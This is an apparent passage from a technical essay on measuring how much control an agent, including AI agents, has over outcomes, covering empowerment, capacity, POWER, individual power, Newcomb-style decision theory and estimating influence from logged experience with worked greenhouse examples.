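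An agent might not choose its actions at random. Mutual information, calculated from how the agent actually behaves, measures how much difference its behaviour makes, while capacity measures how much difference its available actions could make. Suppose an office assistant program has sent 10,000 emails and never used its permission to delete the company archive. Its behaviour so far has carried no information about whether the archive survives, but its capacity to affect the archive is 1 bit if deletion always works. An assessor who estimates control from logs of ordinary use will miss that capacity. But a nonzero capacity doesn't mean the program will ever delete anything.

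### Horizon, senses and feedback

Empowerment also depends on how many steps the agent has. To calculate it for n steps, the assessor treats each sequence of n actions as a single action and looks at what the agent observes at the end. The robot on the open floor can reach 13 squares in two steps and 61 in five, so its empowerment rises from 2.32 bits for one step to 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five.

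Empowerment doesn't always increase when an agent has more steps to act. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and three states, one of which is a trap the agent can't leave. They convert empowerment into the effective number of results the agent can choose among. From one starting state, this number is 1.71 after one step, 2.17 after two and 2.02 after five. The five-step number is lower, at 1.38, for an agent that picks every action sequence equally often, because many of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap.

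*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent values later results relative to earlier ones. This is a fair objection to empowerment as a general theory of what agents want, but it matters less for an assessor, who can usually take the horizon from the decision at hand, such as the time before a supervisor next checks on the agent.

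Empowerment depends just as much on what the agent can observe afterwards. A caretaker that looks only at the tray in the morning has an empowerment of 0.148 bits. If it also looks at the switch, its empowerment rises to 1 bit, because the switch shows exactly what it did. If it looks at neither, its empowerment is zero, even though the tray's survival depends on its actions as much as before. A caretaker that is unknowingly heating the greenhouse next door also has no empowerment over the plants there. An assessor concerned about those plants should measure the channel from the caretaker's actions to the plants, whether or not the caretaker can see them.

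Information the agent has before it acts can raise the figure too. Salge and colleagues report that an agent's average empowerment never falls, and may rise, when it can tell more of the world's states apart. The greenhouse gives these values for the channel from the heater to survival:

| What the caretaker knows at dusk | Average empowerment | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the night | 0.148 bits | 0.4 |
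| Whether there will be frost | 0.309 bits | 0.4 |
| Whether there will be frost and a power cut | 0.4 bits | 0.4 |

With full knowledge, the caretaker has 1 bit of empowerment on the 40% of nights when the heater matters and none on the rest. The extra empowerment arises because the caretaker can now separate the heater's effect from the weather's, and it doesn't save any more trays. A burglar who must enter a code into the 1,000-code safe without knowing the right one has the same 0.001 chance whatever he enters, so his empowerment over the safe is zero. If he sees the code, his empowerment rises to 1 bit and, unlike the caretaker's, his influence rises too. So a new sensor that raises an agent's empowerment may or may not give it more control over the outcome, and the assessor has to check influence to find out.

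Finally, the assessor has to decide whether the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance or reacts as it goes. Suppose a lever switches the greenhouse vent between open and closed. In the first hour, the wind leaves the vent in either position with equal probability, and in the second, the caretaker can pull the lever or not. If the caretaker decides at the start, the vent ends up open half the time whatever it chooses, so its empowerment over the vent is zero. If it checks the vent before deciding, it can produce either position and has 1 bit of empowerment.

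Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that most calculations used action sequences fixed in advance, and they expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. The vent example shows that it can make a large difference. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) lets every action depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and counts the whole course of events instead of only the final state. The resulting value is never lower than the one for fixed sequences. This measure is the better choice for an AI agent that reads the result of each command before giving the next.

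### Control as a reduction in uncertainty

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd measure control by how much it narrows down the state of a system. They subtract the entropy of the state after the controller acts from the entropy before: ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). The vent's position has an entropy of 1 bit after the wind has moved it. A caretaker that acts without looking leaves the entropy at 1 bit, so ΔH is zero. A caretaker that looks first, and closes the vent whenever it is open, reduces the entropy to zero, so ΔH is 1 bit.

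Their earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proves a limit on what looking can add:

ΔH with feedback ≤ best ΔH without feedback + I(X;C)

Here C is the state of the controller, so I(X;C) is the information it has gathered about the system. Each bit it senses allows at most one bit of extra entropy reduction. Suppose the caretaker misreads the vent's position one time in ten. Its reading carries 0.531 bits. The vent ends up closed 90% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.469 bits and a reduction of 0.531, exactly the limit. If someone claims that a controller keeps a system steadier than its sensors and its best fixed action allow, either the claim is wrong or the controller has a source of information that the assessor has missed.

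*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this approach to chaotic systems and applies it to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

Counting only reductions in entropy is a problem because some actions make the world less predictable. If the heater is normally off, turning it on reduces the entropy of survival from 1 bit to 0.469. If it is normally on, turning it off raises the entropy by the same amount, so the switch gets a negative score even though it has the same influence over the seedlings. Touchette and Lloyd recognise actions that raise entropy, but their measure doesn't count such an increase as control.

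Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated infant whose kicks move a hanging toy. An entropy-based model learned that a kick had an effect when the kick moved the toy by a predictable amount, but did not learn this when the kick sent the toy at random towards one of two separate positions. The model was their own variant, so this is evidence about a family of measures, not a direct test of Touchette and Lloyd's formula.

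Their alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution of outcomes into another. It detected the effect of the kick in both cases. It also reflects the size of an effect, so it distinguishes a heater that warms the air by ten degrees from one that warms it by a tenth of a degree. By contrast, both heaters have a capacity of 1 bit if the thermometer is precise enough.

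Xu and Triesch's objection mostly doesn't apply to mutual information and capacity, because capacity is above zero whenever two actions lead to different distributions of results, even if one distribution is more random. Entropy reduction is still useful, because an agent can affect a result without being able to choose it. A vandal who can only smash the thermostat, for example, makes the temperature erratic but can't choose what it will be. An assessor should look for a fall in entropy when asking whether an agent can hold a system at a target, but not when asking how much disruption it could cause.

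### Influence over things that matter

None of these measures depends on what anyone wants, so they can help identify useful situations before anyone specifies a task. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, without specifying the taxi's task. Empowerment was generally higher in the middle than in the corners, and it rose around a waiting passenger, because picking the passenger up gave the taxi a new way to affect the world.

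But an agent can also have many bits of influence over things that don't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot that decides which parts of the environment respond to the person. In one arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, but nothing connected with the goals responds. The person then has 9 bits of empowerment, because there are 8³ = 512 distinguishable courses of events, but cannot reach any of the goals.

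In the other arrangement, the switches don't work, but the person is certain to reach any goal they pursue. There are only 13 possible courses of events, since the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the arrangement where the useless switches work, and adding more switches would widen the gap in empowerment without limit.

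One way to bring goals in is to average over many of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER, which is the average reward an agent could obtain if it acted optimally for each of a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number. V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over the reward functions.

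Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can either stay there or move permanently to a second state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1), so a thousandth option adds almost nothing. When there are only two possible final states, POWER is influence on a different scale. In the greenhouse, if what happens to the tray is permanent, POWER is 0.5 + 0.4/6 = 0.567.

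POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that even an inescapable dead end has the highest possible POWER if the only goal is to be there. Giving every state an independent reward doesn't solve the problem of the useless switches, because every setting of the board then counts as something a person might want. For a patient agent, with γ close to 1, the board with its 128 settings has a POWER of about 0.99, while the arrangement in which the person can reach all four goals has five states and a POWER of about 0.83. The assessor can avoid this mistake only by supplying goals that people might really have.

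Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham instead start from a list of such goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt their measure, individual power, which uses the probability C(g) that the person would achieve each goal g if they pursued it:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is at least 1, and higher values favour a few reliable goals over many doubtful ones. With ζ = 1, the arrangement with four certain goals has an individual power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The board of useless switches has an individual power of minus infinity, because every probability in the sum is zero. The greenhouse, where the two goals are for the seedlings to survive and for them to die, has an individual power of log₂(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.485 bits.

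The next table compares the measures in three cases: a greenhouse with no heater, where survival depends on chance; the ordinary heater; and a switch that completely determines survival.

| Measure | No heater | Ordinary heater | Complete control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Capacity, in bits | 0 | 0.148 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.667 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1, in bits | 0 | 0.485 | 1 |

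Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that individual power is linked to empowerment through what they call goal revelation, the information an observer gains from the results about which goal the person was pursuing. If the goals are equally likely and no two can be satisfied at once, individual power guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. Suppose the caretaker is equally likely to want the seedlings alive or dead, and sets the heater accordingly. Its individual power guarantees at least 0.119 bits of goal revelation, the actual amount is 0.147 bits, and its empowerment is 0.148 bits.

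An agent that can achieve many different goals must have high empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can achieve even one. So empowerment is most useful to an assessor when it is low. By Pinsker's inequality, if an agent has C bits of empowerment, its influence over any outcome it observes can't exceed the square root of 1.39 × C. Empowerment of 0.01 bits, for example, limits influence to about 0.12. If empowerment is high, the assessor still has to look at particular outcomes.

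Goal revelation isn't a substitute for control either. In another example, 90% of the time an interface gives a user whichever of two goals they pursue. If someone swaps the connections so that pursuing each goal produces the other, and the user carries on as before, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the chance of success falls from 0.9 to zero. A user who discovered the swap could press the other button. The user therefore can't succeed with their present beliefs but still has an action that would work, like the burglar who could enter 417 but doesn't know to.

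The measures often disagree even when nobody has designed the example to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five goals. Empowerment and goal revelation gave the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by individual power did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than the researchers' comparison to a coin flip suggests. The researchers note that every outcome in these environments was somebody's possible goal. Real environments contain many outcomes that nobody cares about, so agreement there may be much lower.

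If the assessor can name the outcomes that matter, it is usually best to measure influence over each one, or individual power if a single figure is needed. Capacity is better for screening an agent whose possible goals are unknown, as long as the assessor measures capacity on the parts of the world that could be harmed.

### What the calculations cost

Measuring an agent's influence over one outcome takes comparatively little computation. The assessor solves two planning problems, one to find the policy that makes the outcome most likely and one to find the policy that makes it least likely. Measuring individual power requires solving about one planning problem for each goal on the list. POWER requires solving one for each reward function in a sample large enough for the average to stabilize. Entropy reduction requires calculating only two entropies once the assessor has chosen a policy,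 though finding the best policy requires a search.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Jung and colleagues found that the computation in each pass of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm grows with the square of that number. With five possible actions at each step, five steps give 3,125 sequences and about 10 million pairs, and ten steps give nearly 10 million sequences and about 95 trillion pairs. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged the method too slow for a robot that has to calculate its empowerment as it moves.

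Their faster method assumes that the results of each action follow a bell curve and that the components of states and actions are statistically independent. The method correctly gave a simulated pendulum the most empowerment when it was upright, but this was an easy test because the pendulum met the independence condition. A bell curve has a single peak, so it would poorly describe the results of an action that leaves a tray either thriving or dead.

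Approximations can also make an agent look more capable than it is. To predict several steps ahead, Jung and colleagues fed the average prediction for each step into the next and ignored the uncertainty around it. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the variability of the final result. The results of different actions then look easier to tell apart, so the empowerment estimate comes out too high. They considered the error negligible over the three to five steps they used, but it could become serious over longer horizons.

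Empowerment over a continuous quantity also depends on how precisely the agent can measure it. If a heater has 100 settings that produce temperatures a millionth of a degree apart, an agent with a perfect thermometer can tell them all apart, and its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. An agent with a real thermometer can't distinguish any of them, and its empowerment is practically zero. Jung and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to their simulations to avoid counting such tiny differences, so their figures depend partly on how much noise they added. An assessor should use the precision of the agent's real sensors, or the smallest difference that matters for the decision.

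Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, divide empowerment by the energy the agent uses. They warn that the resulting figures are comparable only if the assessors drew the same boundary around the agent and used the same horizon, noise, level of detail and method of counting energy use. Apart from the energy accounting, the same conditions apply to empowerment itself. If one robot has 3 bits of empowerment over one step and another has 5 bits over ten, the figures don't show which has more control.

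## Deciding whether correlation without causation counts as control

The measures so far capture how an outcome changes when someone sets the agent's action and leaves everything else alone. But if the environment contains a predictor or a copy of the agent, an outcome can vary with an action that doesn't cause it. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the case may then calculate different values for the agent's influence, one almost 1 and the other zero.

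### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already examined the agent. If it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left that box empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all of this.

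Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare two standard ways of valuing the choices. Evidential decision theory values each action by what the agent should expect if it learned that it had taken that action:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The choice can't alter a box that is already full or empty, so let p be the probability that it is full:

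- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did.

The two theories disagree about how much the agent influences whether the box is full. The evidential calculation gives 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the causal calculation gives zero. If the predictor's accuracy is R, the evidential influence is R − (1 − R), or 2R − 1. On the evidential calculation, taking one box gains that fraction of $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it is the better choice when 2R − 1 is more than 0.001, or R is more than 0.5005. The theories therefore recommend different choices even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

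*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) derives the same threshold. Neal thinks many people would still take one box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, whereas Nozick presumed that everyone would take both. Philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey cited in *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021), 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Most of the rest were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

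### The case for counting only causes

Suppose a friend can see inside the opaque box. Whether the box is full or empty, she will tell the agent that taking both boxes would leave it $1,000 richer than taking only the opaque one. The agent knows this without asking her, so it seems perverse not to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* bases the theory on the principle that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one.

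People who take one box usually end up richer, which is the obvious objection to causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, since someone who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both. They can also agree that it is rational to become a person who takes one box before the predictor examines them, because the change would then cause the predictor to fill the box.

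Neal argues for taking both boxes by considering how a realistic predictor would work. It might sort people into groups and predict that each person will do what most of the group does. He discusses a story in which a predictor who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

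For this contestant, even the evidential influence is zero, because the box is almost certainly empty whatever she does. Neal therefore holds that a case is a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows about itself changes the predictor's accuracy given the agent's choice. Before inferring an evidential influence of 0.98 from a predictor's track record, an assessor has to check what the agent knows about itself and the predictor's method.

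Neal accepts that an agent should take one box if the predictor works by simulating its thoughts. The agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box gains $1,000,000 with probability 0.5 and loses $1,000 with probability 0.5, for an average gain of $499,500. But this assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets, and Carlsmith objects that a selfish simulation would have no reason to, and that the argument doesn't help with selfish copies.

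### The case for counting correlations

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who reason the same way but choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, defecting pays $1,000 more, so two causal decision theorists both defect and get $1,000 each. Lewis observes in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, with the other's cooperation in place of the full box.

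Carlsmith considers a case where the correlation is exact. A deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, placed far away, receive identical inputs. If the agent writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the copy's whiteboard, even if no signal could travel between them in time. He concludes that the agent in effect controls what its copy does, and that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. The causal calculation includes outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, but those outcomes can't happen.

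An exact copy with identical inputs seems the most convincing case for counting a correlation as control. An agent can't choose differently from such a copy, even by tossing a coin, because their identical inputs would include the result of the toss. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor is sometimes wrong, so an agent can hope to take both boxes and still find $1,000,000.

One reader of the essay commented that it is misleading to call a correlation "control" when some earlier event determines both choices. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith, argues that the whiteboards seem magical to him because he frames the situation wrongly. An assessor can avoid much of this dispute over the word by stating whether "the agent" means one running copy or the program that all the copies run.

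Suppose a nursery installs the same caretaker program in two greenhouses with the same weather and sensor readings. The first copy's heater has no effect on the tray in the second greenhouse. But whenever the first copy heats, so does the second, which raises the second tray's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. The first copy therefore has no causal influence over the second tray, but its evidential influence is 0.4. The program itself has a causal influence of 0.4 over each tray, because rewriting it changes what happens in both greenhouses.

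### The smoking lesion

If every correlation counts as control, an agent may get credit for things it clearly cannot affect. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the evidential calculation gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. But refraining can't remove a lesion. An agent who gives up smoking for this reason loses $1,000 worth of pleasure and is just as likely to die.

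The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that an agent who deliberates carefully won't make this mistake. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, which works by causing a craving. The craving affects 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% smoke. In the whole population, 82% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 18% of non-smokers. But a person who notices her craving already has a 90% chance of having the lesion, and this stays at 90% whether or not she smokes:

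P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving)

Because she already knows about her craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. She therefore has no evidential influence over it, and may as well smoke. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after the craving, or "tickle", that the agent feels.

The defence is a problem for anyone who favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires may cause both its choice and the prediction. If the agent knows those beliefs and desires, its choice gives no further evidence about the box's contents, and evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Eells accepted this result.

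Other philosophers doubt that screening off always works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lewis's objection that a theory of rational choice should also advise agents who don't know their own beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know them without knowing how they produce its choice. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* models forms of deliberation in which introspection does break the correlation. But evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A developer who has run an AI agent thousands of times on the same problem could be such a predictor.

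Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion a confused example, because if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A blackmailer who can predict people's behaviour finds out whether a house has termites that would cost the owner $1,000,000. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases, when the house has no termites and he predicts she will pay, and when it has termites and he predicts she won't.

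Suppose the blackmailer is always right and 1% of houses have termites. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that the house has no termites, so an owner who reasons evidentially pays. But owners who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while owners who would refuse get it 1% of the time and lose an average of $10,000. Termites are equally common in both groups, because a policy of paying affects which owners get letters but not which houses have termites.

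### The case for counting what depends on the decision procedure

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a choice as the output of a fixed procedure. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that any other run of the procedure, or any accurate prediction of it, will give the same output.

They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, so will the other, although neither affects the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and changing one to green would leave the other pink. The agent's choice and her twin's depend on the same procedure, just as both answers depend on the same sum. Whether an agent has the lesion or termites doesn't depend on that procedure, so a functional decision theorist ignores those correlations. She takes one box, cooperates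 with her twin, smokes, and refuses to pay the blackmailer.

Updateless decision theory, a closely related proposal, recommends whatever the agent would have committed to before it learned its present situation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a card game. Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be small.

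If Alice's card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. What she does with a low card therefore helps determine what Bob believes when she has a high one, so an updateless Alice hides low cards too.

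These theories match what an agent's designer can control through ordinary causation. If the designer writes the agent's program before the predictor examines it, choosing a program that takes one box causes the chance of a full box to rise from 0.01 to 0.99. For the same reason, a causal decision theorist would commit in advance to taking one box. She wouldn't commit to avoiding smoking, because that wouldn't lower her chance of cancer.

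The functional answer seems the most plausible of the three because it counts the copy but not the lesion. But it is hard to apply, because a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output. Asking what would happen if it gave a different one is like asking what else would be different if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has a map of what depends on its procedure, and they admit that nobody knows how to construct such a map in general.

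The theory is clear about exact copies and about things that obviously have nothing to do with the agent's reasoning, but many cases lie in between. Demski and Garrabrant report the idea that exact copies are 100% under an agent's "logical control" and that control over similar agents falls off sharply as they become less alike, but they have no rule for how quickly it falls. They add that updateless decision theory works only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world.

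### When an agent can predict itself

All these theories require the agent to consider actions it won't take. Someone outside the problem can do this easily by drawing up a Cartesian frame and comparing the rows. It is harder for an agent that is part of the world it models, because the agent may be able to predict its own choice. If it is certain that it won't take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any result given A is 0/0, which is undefined.

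The philosopher Isaac Levi held that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating. James Joyce replied that they may, and that causal decision theory doesn't need those probabilities anyway. An ideal reasoner with access to its own source code would find Levi's rule hard to follow, because standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, and what a deterministic program will output is a logical truth.

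Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can go. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and the program for its world, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

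It seems obvious that the agent will take the $10. But let P be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". If the agent searches for long enough, it will prove P:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take 10.
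4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this by following the first three steps.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "there is a proof that".
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Nothing in the proof is false. The agent could take the $10, but it acts on a statement that makes doing so look worthless. A caretaker who wrongly thinks the greenhouse heater is useless could at least try it one night. This agent never takes the $10 to see what happens, and thinking for longer only confirms its conclusion.

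Some uncertainty about its own action doesn't necessarily help the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between $1 and $100 who almost always takes the $1. She takes the $100 only if a cosmic ray disrupts her brain, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Reasoning evidentially, she expects to lose $900 if she takes the $100, so she takes the $1. Her figures are accurate only because she acts on them. A causal or functional decision theorist would ignore the correlation with cosmic rays and take the $100.

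Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn that taking the $10 pays $10. But an unexpected action can have different results from a settled policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, but would never hire an agent whose policy was to steal. An agent that learned only from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is profitable.

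### Which assessments depend on the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories agree whenever the agent's action causes every correlation between that action and the rest of the world. The greenhouse meets this condition because nobody predicts the caretaker's actions and the weather doesn't depend on them. The table gives the agent's influence over an outcome in each case. It uses the simplest version of the evidential calculation, in which the agent's self-knowledge doesn't screen off any correlations.

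| Outcome | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caretaker's own seedlings survive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The opaque box is full | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| An exact copy cooperates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The seedlings next door survive, with the same program in both greenhouses | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The agent avoids the cancer | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| The house has no termites, once the letter has arrived | 0 | 1 | 0 |

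An assessor can usually tell whether the theory matters by checking whether anything in the environment runs the agent's program or predicts its choices. If nothing does, the causal figure is enough, and any other correlation is a reason to look for a common cause. If something does, the assessor should report both the causal and functional figures and name the predictor or copy that explains the difference.

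The assessor should also use the same theory to measure perceived and actual control. An agent that reasons functionally will estimate its influence over the opaque box at 0.98. An assessor who counts only causes would put that influence at zero and might call the agent overconfident, even though the agent has made no factual mistake about the boxes or the predictor.

Copies also create a risk of counting the same control more than once. If a thousand greenhouses run the same program with the same inputs, crediting every copy with influence over every tray gives a million claims of control over a thousand trays. It is simpler to assess the program once, list all the trays its output affects, and record each copy's causal influence over its own tray separately.

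## Estimating control from experience

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows the probabilities. A new caretaker doesn't know how often the power fails or whether heat helps seedlings. It has to estimate its influence using only a record of what it did each dusk and what it found each morning.

### Counting nights

Suppose the record covers 20 nights:

| | Tray survived | Tray died |
|---|---|---|
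| Heater on | 9 | 1 |
| Heater off | 5 | 5 |

The contingency, ΔP, is the share of heated trays that survived minus the share of unheated trays that survived:

ΔP = 9/10 − 5/10 = 0.4

ΔP depends on all four cells. If nine out of ten heated trays survived, but nine out of ten unheated trays did too, ΔP would be zero. ΔP can also be negative. If the heater overheated the seedlings and ΔP were −0.4, the caretaker would still have an influence of 0.4, because it could leave the heater off.

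This record happens to match the true probabilities exactly, but another 20 nights could easily give a ΔP of 0.2 or 0.6. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from one record to the next, is √(0.9 × 0.1/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 0.18. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.76. To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate, the caretaker would need about 136 heated nights and 136 unheated ones.

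Comparing the best and worst results can also overstate control when an agent has many actions. Suppose the greenhouse has ten vents, none of which does anything, and the caretaker tries each of them on ten nights. If half of all trays survive, the highest survival rate for a vent will typically exceed the lowest by nearly 0.5. An assessor who uses this difference to measure influence will report a large influence where there is none. Testing those two vents again on new nights, and using only the new results, removes the bias.

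### When the agent's own policy misleads it

A caretaker with a reliable frost forecast might heat only on frosty nights. We saw earlier that its log makes the heater look harmful. In 100 typical nights the log would contain these figures:

| | Nights | Trays survived |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on (all frosty) | 50 | 40 |
| Heater off (all mild) | 50 | 50 |

Survival is 80% with heating and 100% without, so ΔP is −0.2, but the true effect of the heater is +0.4. The estimate is wrong because frost affects both the caretaker's decision and the seedlings, a problem statisticians call confounding. Every entry in the log is correct, and a longer log would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

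One remedy is to compare nights with the same weather. Suppose the caretaker sometimes departs from its rule, so that it heats on 45 of the 50 frosty nights and 5 of the 50 mild ones. The raw figures are still misleading, with 82% survival on heated nights and 90% on unheated ones. But on frosty nights alone, 80% of heated trays survive and no unheated ones do, while on mild nights every tray survives. Averaging the two differences, 0.8 and 0, gives the correct 0.4. This method works only if the log records the frost and the caretaker sometimes departs from its rule. If it always heats in a frost, there are no unheated frosty nights to compare with the heated ones.

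The more reliable remedy is for the caretaker to toss a coin each dusk to decide whether to turn on the heater. Nothing about the night can influence the coin, so heated and unheated nights will on average have the same mix of mild weather, frost and power cuts, and of everything the caretaker didn't think to record. Any systematic difference in survival must then come from the heater.

Each unheated night kills an extra 0.4 of a tray of seedlings on average. The caretaker can reduce the loss by using a biased coin. If it leaves the heater off on a random tenth of nights, it loses only four extra trays in 100 nights, but it learns more slowly.

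### The actor and the spectator

ΔP suits a single action with a yes-or-no result. A more general approach tests whether knowing the action improves predictions of what comes next. For the 20 nights in the record, a "spectator" model leaves out the heater setting and predicts a 0.7 chance of survival for every tray, which is the overall rate (14/20). An "actor" model includes the setting and predicts 0.9 with heating and 0.5 without.

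A model's score is the sum, over all nights, of the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that night's result. The score is measured in nats, and a score closer to zero is better.

- Spectator: 14 ln 0.7 + 6 ln 0.3 = −12.22
- Actor: 9 ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 + 10 ln 0.5 = −10.18

The actor model is better by about 2 nats, which means that it makes the record e^2.04, or nearly eight times, as probable.

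This overstates the evidence that the heater works. The actor model fits two rates to the record and the spectator model fits only one, so the actor model always fits at least as well, even if the heater is useless. A common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each extra fitted number. Here that is ½ ln 20, or 1.5 nats, which leaves the actor model ahead by 0.5 nats, or odds of about 1.7 to 1. Akaike's criterion is milder and subtracts 1 nat.

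Shuffling the results also shows how weak the evidence is. If we deal 14 living trays and 6 dead ones at random into two groups of ten, a given group gets at least nine living ones about 7% of the time. After 20 nights, a caretaker with no other information should lean only slightly towards believing that the heater works. If the same survival rates continued, it would take about 66 nights to reach odds of 100 to 1 by the stricter allowance.

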